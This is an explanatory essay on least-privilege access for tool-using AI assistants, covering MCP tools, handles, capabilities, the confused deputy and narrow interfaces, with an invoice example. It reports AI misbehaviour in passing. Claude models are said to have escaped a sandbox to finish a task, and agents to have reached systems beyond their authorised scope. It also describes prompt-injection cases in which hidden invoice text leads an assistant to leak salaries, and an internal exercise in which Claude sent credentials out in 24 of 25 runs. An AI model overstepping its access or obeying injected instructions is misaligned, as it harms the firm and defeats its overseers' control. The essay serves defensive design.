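# Least-privilege access to files, data and services for tool-using AI systems

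## How an AI system reaches files and services

A language model only produces text. To open a file, query a database or send an email, an AI system needs a second program, called the host. The host runs the model, picks out the requests it writes in an agreed format, passes them on and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Each function the model can request in this way is a tool, and the model writes the tool's arguments. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe this pattern as a model calling tools in a loop. In their example, a user asks for mentions of an event in recent emails to be summarised and saved to a text file. That request can trigger a mailbox search, several retrievals and a write to the disk, none of which the user spelled out.

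Designers can give an AI system raw access, meaning it can use a shell (a program that runs typed commands), any file path or any web address. They can also give it named objects, such as "invoice 417", and have an intermediate program find the real file or database record. This second arrangement is a mapped interface, and the code that translates the names is its mapping layer. Supporters of mapped interfaces usually cite the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs. Critics usually object that somebody has to work out beforehand what the task needs, and may get it wrong.

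Hosts and tools increasingly communicate through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese technical article. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and resources, which are pieces of data with identifiers. It may run on the user's own machine or remotely. The host sends "tools/list" to find out which tools a server offers and "tools/call", with a tool's name and arguments, to request an action. Earlier revisions of MCP linked successive requests in a session. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, a change that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as a move to a stateless design. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, an identifier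 that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. That revision is still the latest, and the maintainers' roadmap at Model Context Protocol (2026) sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next.

### The path of one call

When an employee asks the firm's assistant which of a supplier's invoices are still unpaid, the host fetches the list of tools and gives the model their descriptions before it responds. Leaving tools off this list can serve as a first restriction, because a model is unlikely to request a tool it has never seen described. The Model Context Protocol's draft text on tools lets a server shorten the list to match the permissions attached to the caller's credentials. However, a shorter list does not block calls. If the server doesn't also check incoming calls, it will run an unlisted tool for anyone who guesses its name.

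The model now writes a request, such as a call to the tool "get_invoice" with the argument 417. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The host parses the text and can see both the conversation and the proposed action, so it is the natural place for a policy about the task. The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's consent. The host can check the arguments against the tool's declared format, refuse the call, or show it to the employee and wait for approval. Asking for approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw.

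A call to a remote server may pass through a gateway. Since the July revision, every request to a remote server carries its method and tool name in the HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request. A server can also mark individual arguments, such as a region, to be copied into headers. A gateway can therefore block a call to a tool without reading the body. However, the headers may not include every argument. They might name "get_invoice", for example, but omit the invoice number, 417.

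The server matches invoice number 417 to a file or a database row. It is often the only program on the path built to recognize an invoice and find where the firm keeps it. MCP's draft text is strictest here. It requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, whereas most of the corresponding duties for the client (the part of the host that communicates with the server) are recommendations. The protocol's designers also decided that servers should not read the whole conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but it means the server cannot check whether invoice 417 is relevant to the employee's request.

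To read the file, the server has to ask the operating system, which compares the account the server runs under with the file's permissions. The operating system applies this check to every program, and the check does not depend on the model's cooperation. It is also coarse, because it uses only the account, path and operation, and cannot distinguish between suppliers or tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that rules written at too low a level become brittle, while rules written at too high a level may lack a reliable enforcement mechanism.

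The contents then travel back through the server and the host to the model. Checking them on the way matters because the file may contain text that changes what the model does next. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work, through proxies that enforce file and network policy and can inspect results before the model reads them. Refusals return to the model the same way. MCP's maintainers recommend that clients show the model any error from a tool's execution so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible when the model has mistyped a date, but it also means that the model may keep retrying a refused action, adjusting each attempt in response to the last refusal.

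No single component on this path has all the information about a request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They argue for deciding permission at each call, taking into account the task and the chain of delegation, instead of granting a broad credential at the start and trusting everything that follows.

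### Principles from 1975

The argument for checking each call is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote about computers shared by many people who should not all have the same authority. One of their examples could also serve as a tool specification today. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the list of everyone on the flight. The first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles, three of which matter most in the design of tool access.

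Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error to what the permissions allow. They added that granting fewer permissions leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates a misuse.

Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also calls for caution about reusing an earlier result to save time, since the permissions may have changed. Start-up is easy to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code, all caused by the program processing input from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder.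 In the plainest case, a command in the project's settings ran without consent. The consent check worked but came too late, so Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying the reading and execution of project settings until the user had accepted.

Fail-safe defaults mean that access decisions rest "on permission rather than exclusion": the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly allowed. An allowlist, a list of what is permitted, is the simplest form of this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because its mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets an entry on an allowlist, the system refuses access that it should allow, and a user soon complains. Forgetting an entry on a list of forbidden things allows access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

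All three principles depend on a guard that behaves the same way each time. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the model cannot be that guard because its behaviour is probabilistic. Even if it correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. They also identify a problem for least privilege that was less pronounced in the 1975 setting. The developer of an ordinary application knows its purpose and can declare its permissions in advance, but an assistant's purpose depends on what the user asks and may change with the next request.

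Many tools run with ambient authority, which is the opposite of least privilege. Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of the account it runs under, regardless of what it has been asked to do. A text editor, for example, can open any file that its user can open. This was tolerable as long as the user picked the file. When a model writes the path, anything that influences the model's output can reach everything the account can access. A study by Bühler and colleagues, reviewed by Surapani and colleagues, showed that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machines. Such a server can become a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its permissions gets it to use them.

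### Three ways a call goes wrong

The model may make a mistake, such as misreading the request, picking the wrong folder, or taking a step that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers do not expect this risk to disappear as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Laboratories reported in 2026 that their agents had reached systems outside their authorised scope. Anthropic, for one, has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to confine them, to finish a task.

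The second danger is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, which can be an invoice, an email or a web page. It is hard to eliminate because the underlying behaviour is useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is also outside text that changes what the model does. Training helps considerably. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a firm that accepts documents from strangers all year.

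Users also cause trouble, through malice or carelessness. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare the model's actions with the user's wishes had little to detect, because the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, and a network control that blocked the transfer regardless of intent. These permission limits would work equally well against a mistaken model or a poisoned document.

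### Four interfaces to the same invoices

The effect of such limits depends on where the designer sets them. Suppose a firm's assistant must list one supplier's unpaid invoices. The firm's file share holds 12,000 files, of which 2,000 are in the directory /srv/finance. Those 2,000 include contracts and 300 invoices, 14 of them from this supplier. Payroll is in a neighbouring directory on the same share, /srv/finance-payroll. The assistant must read all 14 invoices to find out which are unpaid.

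| Interface | What the model writes | Files within reach | Files beyond the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shell with the employee's rights | any command | 12,000 | 11,986 |
| B: read_file(path), limited to /srv/finance | a file path | 2,000 | 1,986 |
| C: invoice objects | an invoice number | 300 | 286 |
| D: handles issued for this task | one of 14 handles | 14 | 0 |

Interface A is pure ambient authority. The figure of 12,000 understates its access, since a shell can also start other programs and change or delete files wherever the employee may do so. The other three interfaces only allow reading. Interface B still identifies files by path but limits access to one directory, so the restriction depends entirely on the code that decides whether a path lies inside that directory.

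With C, the model no longer handles paths. It asks for invoice 417, and the mapping layer finds the file. Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can touch certain data and that other programs can call only at fixed entry points. With D, a program also looks up the supplier in the firm's records before the model starts and issues 14 handles, the only references the interface will accept. MCP's maintainers advise servers that can identify the caller to treat a handle only as a name and to check the caller's authorisation each time, so a handle that leaks to another user should be useless to them.

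If one of the 14 invoices contains a hidden instruction to include salary figures in the reply, and the model follows it, A lets the model read the payroll files. B prevents this if the path check is sound, but a different instruction could still expose the terms of the firm's contracts. Under C, an instruction could expose the prices that competing suppliers charge. Under D, the model can fetch only the 14 invoices it needs, but the hidden text might still cause it to report a paid invoice as unpaid, which no restriction on reading would prevent.

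D also makes the program that issues the handles, rather than the assistant, responsible for selecting the right invoices. If two of the 14 invoices carry an older spelling of the supplier's name and the lookup misses them, the assistant receives 12 handles and returns a list that may be too short. It might have found the other two with a shell, but it can't tell from the 12 handles that they exist.

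## Naming an object and having permission to use it

To read an invoice, a program must specify which one it wants and have permission to read it. A file path such as /srv/finance/invoice-417.pdf only names the file, and anyone can write it down, even someone with no account at the firm. The permission comes from the account the program runs under. A capability is a reference that both names an object and carries the permission to use it, so a program without a capability for invoice 417 has no way to ask for that invoice. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a technical blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

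The separation causes trouble when one person picks the file and a program opens it with somebody else's permission.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

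The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler held a licence for the directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had worked as intended, and Hardy shows that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could not refuse all other directories, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse SYSX, because that name did not exist when the code was written, and somebody with proper access might want output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed and needed updating for each new one. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence, and to discover the problem they would have had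 to examine every case in which the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. Opening BILL under the user's authority would then have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

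With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would pass it another for his debugging file. He could not pass it one for BILL, because he had none. The compiler would not receive a file name from the user, so it would have nothing to check. Hardy had an interest in this solution because he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. That is a reason for caution about his claim that capability systems usually turned out smaller than their rivals, but his analysis of the accident does not depend on that claim.

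### An assistant in the compiler's place

Suppose the firm's assistant runs under a service account that can read the whole file share, because different employees ask it for different files. A supplier's invoice contains a hidden request for salary figures, and the assistant responds by requesting a payroll file by its path. The operating system confirms that the service account may read payroll files and returns the salaries. The supplier named the file and the firm's account supplied the permission, as the user and the licence did at Tymshare.

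The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's engineers knew which argument held the user's file name, but a model receives the employee's request, the invoice and any emails as text, and it can use a phrase from any of them as a file path. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call such agents "confused deputies by construction". Having the assistant choose whose authority to use for each action would not help much either, since a model that mistook the supplier's instruction for the employee's wish would also use the employee's authority to carry it out.

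*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent opens a resource that it has permission to access but the user does not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative rights runs the query. The definition suggests that a good repair is to make the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

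This repair fails if the employee who receives the poisoned invoice works in payroll. In that case (user, target) is in R, so the request passes even though the supplier chose the file. Capabilities handle this case. An assistant that holds capabilities for 14 invoices, and has no tool that accepts paths, can read a payroll path in a document but can't use it to access the file.

The supplier may still influence what the assistant does with the objects it holds. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes capabilities tied to a purpose, proves that a monitor cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if the monitor ignores the content and quantity of the data. If the assistant may write to the supplier, a capability check will approve the email whatever it contains.

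### Access lists and capabilities

Most file systems record permissions in access control lists, which are lists attached to each object of who may do what with it. Lists and capabilities can look like two ways of storing one table:

| | Invoice 417 | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | read |
| Employee | read | none |
| Payroll clerk | none | read, write |

Permissions can be set out in a table with a row for each program or person and a column for each object. An access list stores each column with its object, while a capability system stores each row with its program or person. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common conclusion that the two are equivalent, because the table leaves out how programs refer to objects and how permissions change.

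An access list records which accounts may use a file. A program must refer to the file some other way, usually by a path, and this separate system of names let Tymshare's user direct the compiler to BILL. A capability both identifies a file and gives the program holding it permission to use that file. Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

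Lists also need stable names for the parties on them, so administrators list accounts rather than individual runs of a program. An assistant working on forty tasks for forty employees still has only one row in the table. A capability system can give each task its own row, because no file has to record the task's name. For least privilege, having separate rows may matter more than the confused deputy problem, since an assistant's needs change with every request.

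Miller and colleagues argue that the spread of capabilities can be controlled and that access can be withdrawn, both of which critics have denied. In a pure capability system, Alice can pass Bob a capability for Carol only if she already holds capabilities for both of them, so a program with no connection to Bob cannot give him anything. To be able to withdraw access later, Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps the switch that turns it off. After she turns it off, Bob still has his capability, but the forwarder no longer passes his messages to Carol.

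Access lists are still more convenient for some purposes. An administrator can find out who can read the payroll file by checking one list, whereas under capabilities she would have to search every holder. White and colleagues (2025) favour capabilities but say that no existing capability system can operate at the scale of a cloud. A firm that wants capabilities for its assistant will probably have to build them on top of the access lists it already has.

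### File descriptors and file pickers

Unix already has something close to a capability, called a file descriptor. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the account's permission, records the open file in a table kept for that program, and returns the entry's position in the table, a small number such as 3. This number is the file descriptor, and the program uses it instead of the path for later reads and writes. Guessing the number doesn't give another program access to the file, because entry 3 in that program's own table is a different file or empty. The entry also determines whether the program may read the file, write to it, or both.

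One program can open a file and pass it to another. When a user redirects a program's output to a file on the Unix command line, the shell opens the file with the user's permissions, then starts the program with the open file's descriptor in place. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file this way, the attempt to open BILL would have failed before the compiler started.

Descriptors have two weaknesses. A Unix program can normally still open other files by path, so descriptors confine it only if a sandbox removes that ability. Unix also checks permission when a program opens a file, so the program can usually keep reading after an administrator withdraws its access. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about reusing an earlier check applies here.

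File pickers use the same arrangement, and users don't need to know about it. A web page cannot browse the user's disk, but it can have the browser open a file dialog. The dialog runs outside the page's control and can show all the user's files, but the page receives only the file the user selects. Many sandboxed desktop and phone applications work the same way. Choosing a file grants access to it, so the user never has to answer a separate question about permissions. This avoids the fatigue that makes approval prompts weak, because the user makes a choice she was going to make anyway instead of judging one the program has made.

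Attaching a document to a chat with an assistant is a grant of this kind, and it works well for one contract or one spreadsheet. It works less well for the supplier's unpaid invoices, because the employee would have to find all 14 files herself, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

### Guessable numbers and random handles

Invoice numbers are usually sequential, so an employee who is allowed to see invoice 417 can easily request 418. If the server checks only that she is logged in and that the invoice exists, it will return 418 even if she isn't allowed to see it. This flaw is known as an insecure direct object reference. The fix is to search only the invoices the caller is allowed to see.

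Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also advises against sequential identifiers. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, warn that predictable identifiers could let an attacker take over another user's workflow or act in another customer's account. They work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, but the advice is standard. Predictable numbering is a smaller problem than failing to check the caller's permission. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, gives the example of pull-request numbers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These are also sequential but harmless, because the number only identifies the item, and GitHub uses the caller's credentials to decide whether to show it.

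Error messages should also avoid revealing which objects exist. *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?* (Madabhushi, 2026) gives the example of a shopping-cart server where every lookup takes the cart's identifier and the caller's identity. The server returns the same message, "not found or unavailable", whether the cart belongs to someone else or does not exist. If the messages differed, a stranger could learn which carts exist by trying many identifiers.

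A server that cannot identify its callers has to rely on keeping its handles secret. Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness for this case, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a server has a million valid handles and an attacker tries a billion guesses a second for a year, the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Random handles also catch some of the model's mistakes. A model that writes 471 instead of 417 may fetch a real but irrelevant invoice, whereas a mistyped random string will almost certainly match nothing.

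A server that requires only the handle treats it as a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Links that open a shared document for "anyone with the link" work this way. Such a handle is a capability under the definition above because it both names the object and carries the permission, but it leaks unusually easily. In a Cryptography mailing list thread on *Capability Myths Demolished*, a contributor named Bill says that a program can get an object capability only by starting with it, receiving it from another program, or creating the object itself. Guessing an invoice number breaks this rule. A long random string prevents guessing, but anyone who can read the string can copy it, and many people and programs may be able to read a handle in a model's context.

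### Handles in MCP

This became a practical matter when MCP dropped sessions, as Alexander proposed in SEP-2567. Until then, a remote server could issue a session identifier, and the host sent it in a header with every later request without showing it to the model. A shop's server could keep one basket per session, so a call to add an item didn't have to specify the basket. Under the proposal, the model calls "create_basket", receives a handle such as "bsk_a1b2c3", and includes it whenever it adds an item or checks out.

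Alexander's main complaint was that nobody could say how long a session lasted. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a basket could disappear before the second item was added. Most desktop applications kept one session open from launch until they closed, so unrelated conversations could share a basket. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that instructions from one conversation could influence another in this way. Sessions also forced everything into a single scope. If a model uses several helper models to shop for one order, they should share a basket but use separate browsers. With handles, the main model gives every helper the same basket handle, and each helper creates its own browser.

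The change broke little. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% made no use of the session identifier in their own code and only 2.5% stored application data under it. He also sees a benefit in keeping handles in the transcript, because reopening a saved conversation restores them to the model. Madabhushi argues that handles also help with oversight, because a person asked to approve "checkout" with no arguments cannot tell which basket the model is about to pay for unless the call includes the handle.

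Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that MCP treats a handle as an ordinary string, which appears first in a result and later in an argument. Each server's developer therefore has to write whatever checks the server needs.

### Replayed and leftover handles

Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, objects that the model can now see the handle, which used to be hidden from it, and can therefore leak it. If a conversation ends up in a support ticket, a chat message or a shared transcript, the handle goes with it, and anyone who copies the handle can present it to the server as their own. Pik works for Backslash, which sells security software for the machines where assistants run, and her article ends by recommending that kind of product.

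Alexander had anticipated the objection. He accepts that handles will appear in places where session identifiers never did, but denies that this creates a new class of flaw. MCP's official Python library looked up sessions by identifier alone, without checking that the caller had opened the session, so any other logged-in user with a leaked identifier could already take over the session. This weakens Pik's contrast between handles and the old sessions, which she describes as bound to a user. She is still right that handles are more exposed, because many more people read transcripts than request headers.

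The defence has three parts, two of which overlap with Pik's advice. Randomness prevents guessing, expiry limits how long a stolen handle works, and an ownership check on every use stops other users from benefiting from a stolen handle. Model Context Protocol's maintainers forbid servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. They suggest storing each object under both the user's identity and the handle, and taking the identity from the verified login, never from an argument the caller supplies. Only the ownership check helps once a stranger has an unexpired handle. A server that cannot identify its users cannot make this check, so Pik's objection largely stands for such servers.

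A stranger may still get past the ownership check, because it verifies who is calling but not who chose the handle. Someone who copies a handle from a support ticket cannot use it himself, but he can put it in a document that the owner's assistant will read, along with an instruction to use it. If the assistant follows the instruction, it presents the handle with the owner's credentials and the server approves the call. As in Hardy's accident, the call applies one party's permission to an object that another party chose.

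A related risk comes from the state objects that a server may send when it pauses a call to ask the user something. The host returns the object with the user's answer so that any copy of the server can continue the work. Unlike a handle, which refers to data the server has kept, a state object may contain the data itself. In a published example from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, the user has to confirm the deletion of three files, and the state object is just an encoded list of those files. A server that acted on the returned list without verifying it could delete files the user had never approved. Randomness would not prevent this, so the server has to sign the object, or otherwise detect changes to it, before acting on it.

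Handles can also remain valid after they are needed. Under the old arrangement, a server could discard a basket when the session ended, although Alexander says the end of a session was never a reliable signal. Now each server needs its own rule, such as deleting baskets after 24 hours without activity. *DelegateGuard* describes a worker program that still holds a valid tool token after the user has cancelled the task. An inactivity limit does little to stop such a program, because each use keeps the token valid for longer. It is safer for the host to tell the server when the task ends, so that the server can delete its record of the handle. All copies of the handle then stop working at once, as with Miller and colleagues' forwarder.

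Expiry restricts the model itself only if the model cannot obtain a new handle. MCP's maintainers recommend that the error for an expired handle indicate that it has expired, so that the model can create a new one and continue. This is sensible for a shopping basket. But if a program issued 14 invoice handles to limit what the assistant could read, the assistant must not be able to issue itself another.

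### Whether a checked handle is still a capability

MCP's maintainers say that on a server with logins "a handle is a name, not a capability". This is right if the server makes the ownership check they recommend. Giving a colleague the handle then doesn't give her access, because permission comes from a short access list, the server's record of who owns the object.

The check also removes one advantage Alexander claims for handles, that a user could share a basket by passing its handle to a colleague. A server that follows the maintainers' security advice would refuse the colleague's call. To share the basket, the owner would have to ask the server to add the colleague to its record, as the owner of an online document does. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Here the model has to carry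 long strings through the conversation, and the server still has to maintain access lists.

A checked handle can still restrict the program that uses it. If handles are random and the server offers no way to list them, an assistant can reach only the objects whose handles someone has given it, even if its user owns many more. A tool that lists all the user's objects removes this restriction. Madabhushi recommends such a tool for carts, because it lets the model choose between "Birthday gifts" and "Office supplies" instead of two meaningless strings. The tool is probably worth having for carts, but for the 14 invoices it would defeat the purpose of issuing handles.

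The presence of a check doesn't settle the matter either, since file descriptors depend on one too. When a program uses file descriptor 3, the operating system treats the number as an index into that program's own table, and the table entry is the capability. A server can treat handles the same way if it records which objects it has given to each task and looks up every handle in the calling task's record. Interface D needs this to accept only the handles issued for the current task. Storing objects by user and handle, as MCP's maintainers suggest, is not enough, because all of an employee's tasks share one identity. The server needs a different credential for each task, and with sessions gone, MCP no longer has a built-in identifier that could even approximate one.

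## Application objects in place of file paths

Under interface C in the invoice example, the mapping layer finds the file, checks that the caller may read it, selects the fields to return and masks some of their contents, so C is only as safe as the code for those steps.

### Reading invoice 417

The firm can offer its invoices as MCP resources. Each resource has a URI, an identifier that starts with a scheme, as web addresses start with "https". Developers may define schemes of their own, according to Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), so the firm's server can use "invoice". When the host sends "resources/list", it receives a reply like this one, cut to two of the 300 invoices:

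```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "resources": [
    { "uri": "invoice://417", "name": "Invoice 417, Arden Paper" },
    { "uri": "invoice://421", "name": "Invoice 421, Arden Paper" }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 0,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The last two fields mean that the list goes out of date immediately and that nobody may share a stored copy between callers.

The host fetches an invoice by sending "resources/read" with the invoice's URI. In MCP's design, the host application decides when to do this, for instance when a user picks an item from a menu, while the model decides when to call a tool. An assistant that has to find 14 invoices on its own will therefore usually need a tool such as "get_invoice" as well. Both routes should run the same code. MCP requires servers to implement access controls for tools but only recommends them for sensitive resources, so a developer who did the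 minimum could protect an invoice fetched through the tool but leave it open to "resources/read".

On either route, the server looks up the number in a table that the model never sees:

| Number | File | Supplier | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | /srv/finance/invoice-417.pdf | Arden Paper | purchasing, accounts |
| 418 | /srv/finance/invoice-418.pdf | Holt Insolvency Law | directors |

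A string that isn't an invoice number matches no row, so the server has nothing to open. If the firm moves its files to another disk, it can update the second column and every URI will still work.

Before opening the file, the server compares the caller's verified identity with the last column. If a buyer in purchasing asks for invoice 418, she should get the same "not found" error as for an invoice that doesn't exist.

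The file contains more than the employee's question requires, so the developer also decides what to return:

| In the file | In the reply |
|---|---|
| Supplier, amount, due date, payment status | unchanged |
| Supplier's bank account | last four digits |
| Contact person's mobile number | left out |
| Supplier's message | left out |

This works best as an allowlist of fields. If suppliers start adding a tax number, it stays out of the reply until someone decides to include it. Masking the bank account number keeps enough of it visible for the assistant to notice when two invoices from one supplier have different accounts. Masking is reliable here because the server knows where the account number begins and ends. In a free-text message, the same number could appear with spaces, in words or in a scanned image, so leaving out the whole message is safer than masking parts of it.

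The reply to "resources/read" then looks like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "contents": [{
    "uri": "invoice://417",
    "mimeType": "text/plain",
    "text": "Arden Paper. 1,240.00 EUR, due 30 October 2026. Unpaid. Account ends in 4821."
  }],
  "ttlMs": 0,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

For the "get_invoice" tool, the developer can add a second check by declaring an output schema, a formal description of the result's structure. Model Context Protocol requires servers to return structured results that match the schema and recommends that clients verify them. But a schema that describes five fields normally accepts a sixth unless the developer adds a line forbidding extra fields, and the protocol's weather example has no such line. The protocol also recommends that servers repeat the structured result as plain text for older clients. If a server filtered only the structured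 copy, it would still send the mobile number to the model in the text copy.

### Approving an invoice

Suppose the firm records approvals in /srv/finance/approvals.csv, which has one line for each of 900 approved invoices. With a general file tool, the model approves invoice 417 by sending back the whole file with one line added:

```json
{
  "name": "write_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "/srv/finance/approvals.csv",
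    "text": "(all 901 lines)"
  }
}
```

With a narrow tool, it sends only the number:

```json
{
  "name": "approve_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice": 417 }
}
```

A model using "write_file" can cancel an old approval by leaving out a line. If it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, it can approve any invoice under any employee's name or overwrite one of the firm's contracts, even when the tool is confined to /srv/finance. The server receives a path and some text, which makes a proper approval hard to distinguish from a forged one.

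The server behind "approve_invoice" can check that the invoice exists, that nobody has approved it yet and that the amount is within this employee's limit. It then writes the line itself, taking her name from the login and the amount from its own records, so the model can't get either one wrong.

Narrow tools also make human review more useful. Few people would compare 901 lines with the previous 900, but most can answer "Approve 1,240.00 EUR to Arden Paper?" A server that pauses the call to ask this can write the question from its own records rather than the model's description.

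A narrow operation can still do serious harm. Approving a fraudulent invoice may cost the firm more than a damaged text file, and an assistant can do it by passing one number to "approve_invoice". The Agentic AI Foundation recommends separating the routes for reads and writes. Its example is GitHub's workflows for AI agents, in which the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes. With this separation, an assistant at the firm that only has to list unpaid invoices would have no way to approve one.

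### Free SQL and filtered views

Databases offer the same choice. One of Model Context Protocol's sample tools, "execute_sql", takes a region and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A gateway can restrict the region, but the query is whatever the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "region": "us-west1",
    "query": "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Arden Paper'"
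  }
}
```

The condition at the end looks like a restriction, but the model wrote it and can leave it out next time. A filtered view puts the condition beyond the model's reach. A view is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW arden_invoices AS
SELECT number, amount, due_date, status
FROM invoices
WHERE supplier = 'Arden Paper';
```

The SELECT line chooses the columns and the WHERE line chooses the rows. The administrator then gives the server's database account permission to read the view but not the underlying table. Even arbitrary SQL then returns nothing about other suppliers, because the database applies the permission to every query, although the model could still send one that takes an hour to run. The account matters more than the tool's name, because "execute_sql" is the database equivalent of a shell under an administrator's account but a fairly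 narrow tool under an account that can read only this view.

A firm with 80 suppliers won't want a separate view for each one. Many databases can instead attach a filter to the table itself that limits rows according to the user running the query. This works only if the server passes the employee's identity to the database. If the server connects under one shared account, the filter applies the same limits to every employee.

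Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that gives agents access to data without exposing the database's schema, its internal layout of tables and columns. An administrator configures entities, named objects such as "invoice", and sets each role's permissions. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language tools* lists seven tools for working with these entities, including "read_records", "delete_record" and "execute_entity", which runs a procedure stored in the database. The model fills in the tool's arguments, and the server's query builder writes all the SQL.

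The trade-press article *Microsoft Brings SQL to the Agentic Era With SQL MCP Server* reports that Microsoft deliberately left out free-form SQL because complex queries written by a model are the most likely to contain subtle errors. A query builder prevents badly written queries but not well-formed requests for the wrong records. The server has a fixed set of seven tools, which saves space in the model's context however large the database is. Each tool is therefore general, so "delete_record" works on any entity that allows it. An administrator restricts the tools in the configuration, where each can be switched off for everything or for a single entity. A reviewer has to read that configuration, because the list of tools looks the same whether the firm has been cautious or careless.

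### Templates and the file scheme

A server with 300 invoices can publish one URI template, such as "invoice://{number}", instead of listing each invoice. The host requests the available templates with "resources/templates/list" and fills in the invoice number. The example in the current Model Context Protocol specification is "file:///{path}", named "Project Files" and described as "Access files in the project directory".

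This template looks like raw access to paths. Whoever fills the gap can write any path, and the description sets no limit. A server could publish the same description and return files from anywhere on the disk. The maintainers' current text requires servers to sanitise the paths in "file" URIs so that a request can't reach files outside the intended directory. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2025), from the previous revision, has the same template but only a general requirement to validate URIs.

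However, both revisions state that "file" resources need not correspond to a physical filesystem. A server may answer a request for file:///project/src/main.rs from a database, an archive or a table of 20 hand-picked documents, and the URI does not show which source it uses.

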